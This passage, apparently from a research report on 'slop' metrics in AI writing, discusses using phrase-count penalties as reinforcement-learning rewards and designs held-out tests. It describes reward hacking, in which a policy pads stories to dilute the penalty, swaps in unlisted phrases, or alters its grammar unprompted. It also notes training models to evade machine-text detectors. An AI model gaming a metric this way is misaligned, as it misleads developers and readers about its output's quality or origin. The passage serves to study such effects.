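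### Slop counts as rewards

Reinforcement learning offers another way to train against a slop metric. A developer could use the reward

reward = judge's score − λ × listed phrases per 1,000 words,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Published experiments that use a plain slop count like this are hard to find, so its likely effects have to be inferred from how the training works and from similar penalties.

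Because the formula penalises the rate of listed phrases, the policy can reduce the penalty by padding a story. If λ is 0.5, a 1,000-word story with six listed phrases loses 3 points. Adding 500 words that contain no listed phrases lowers the rate to four per 1,000 words and the penalty to 2 points, although all six phrases are still there. Penalising the total number of phrases would remove this incentive but would favour shorter stories.

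The penalty would also lose its influence once it had worked, because it matters only when some rollouts in a group contain more listed phrases than others. Once none of them contain the phrases, the judge's score alone determines which stories the update favours. If the judge scores ornate prose highly, the update will then favour ornate phrases that are not on the list. A fixed list would not penalise those phrases, which is a reason to keep changing the penalties during training, as Baldo and colleagues did using faults that a language model described.

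Penalizing a model for length can also change its grammar. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) describes training in which a model lost reward for longer answers and could include or omit an optional "that". Without an additional penalty to keep the model close to its starting version, it omitted the word more than 98% of the time, even with the weakest length penalty. People include or omit it depending on context. Nobody had told the model to change its grammar. Its answers remained correct, so a test of correctness would have missed the change. A penalty on slop could likewise change features of the prose that the metric does not count.

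An informal experiment in 2026 tested a slop count as a target for rewriting, without training a model. A blogger who drafts essays with a model's help first had a model choose the best of five versions of a paragraph, and found its choice worse than the original. In a blind comparison of human paragraphs with model rewrites, the blogger preferred the human text in 90% of cases, while the model grader preferred the human text in 5%. A developer who used such a grader as the only reward would train the policy towards prose the blogger disliked.

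The blogger then replaced the single grader with a program that counted signs of machine style from a list and a panel of model critics, each checking for one kind of faulty reasoning. After six rounds of rewriting, the slop count was usually at or close to zero. The critics almost always still found faults, but few were serious. In a blind test on 40 other paragraphs, the blogger clearly preferred this method's rewrites to single rewrites by a strong model, and chose them over the human originals about half the time, as chance would predict.

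This suggests that a slop count can help when a separate check covers the content. But all the preferences came from one person, who designed the procedure and recognised some of the human paragraphs. The blogger found the rewritten prose a bit flat, which neither the counter nor the critics had measured.

Developers can also train a model to score low on classifiers that detect machine text, so a low score is then poor evidence that a person wrote the text.

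### Testing with patterns and readers that training did not use

A held-out metric is a measure that played no part in training, so it can still test the result. Paech and colleagues held out prompts, testing their models on 1,000 Reddit prompts that were not in the training data and on 96 prompts from EQ-Bench, with similar results. These tests show that the models avoided the listed patterns in new stories, but not what happened to patterns outside the list.

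To test whether the training changed more than the listed patterns, a researcher could split the list at random, train the model to avoid one half, and count both. If the patterns in the training half become 90% rarer and those in the other half become 60% rarer, the model has probably changed a wider habit. If the other half stays as common as before, the model has only learned to avoid the patterns it was trained on. If the other half becomes more common, its patterns may be serving as replacements. Related forms such as "flicker" and "flickering" have to go into the same half, or the result will overstate how far the training generalizes. The test also needs a separate check on quality, because a model that repeats a single word would pass.

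In an independent test of the retrained Gemma 3 27B, Mozo Quesada and colleagues counted how often its stories opened with the same four words. The frequency of the most common opening fell by about half in English but was unchanged in Spanish. If the training list was mostly English, as seems likely, some of the effect spread beyond the listed phrases but not to Spanish.

Held-out material works only as long as developers cannot train on it. *SlopBench* labels 38 of its 112 writing tasks as held out, but publishes them in plain text with the others and acknowledges that the label currently has no effect.

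A new list, built from texts written after retraining, can show which phrases the model now overuses. Old lists become less useful even when no one deliberately trains against them. Across the 18 current models in *SlopBench*, the median rate of "delve" and "tapestry" was no higher than in human writing from before ChatGPT. This held for emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat. But em dashes were far more common in every model's output than in any of the human texts. Part of that gap may come from comparing models with tweets and chat messages, where people rarely typed em dashes.

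A measure without a list, such as the Slop Ratio, does not go out of date in this way, but a developer can train against it too. The naming method with the running count reduced the ratio by 95%, partly because it rejects names that would raise it. Its stories reused names even less than human fiction does, so a lower score does not always mean more humanlike naming. Without the rejection rule, the ratio still fell by 89% when the model proposed five sets of names with a probability for each and the program picked one according to those probabilities.

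For this reason, Mozo Quesada and colleagues also asked readers. Three people, one of them the first author, compared pairs of stories without knowing how the characters had got their names. Twelve pairs matched a story from the naming method with an ordinary one. The majority found the method's names more natural in six pairs, preferred the ordinary names in two, and had no preference in four. They found the ordinary story more creative in seven of the ten pairs where they had a preference. Chance could easily produce either result. The metric improved by 95% with no clear change in readers' judgments, though a test this small would have missed all but a very large change. If readers really preferred one version 60% of the time, a researcher would need about 190 pairs with a clear preference to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

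Readers can also notice faults that no list contains. Shaib and colleagues give the example "The earthen area that formerly held the puddle was now dry", where a person would write that the puddle had dried up. The grammar is correct, and none of the words is typical of chatbots. Expert readers caught the disguised o1-pro articles partly through such odd choices. To learn whether training has improved a model's prose, a researcher would need such readers to compare stories the model wrote before and after training, without knowing which are which.
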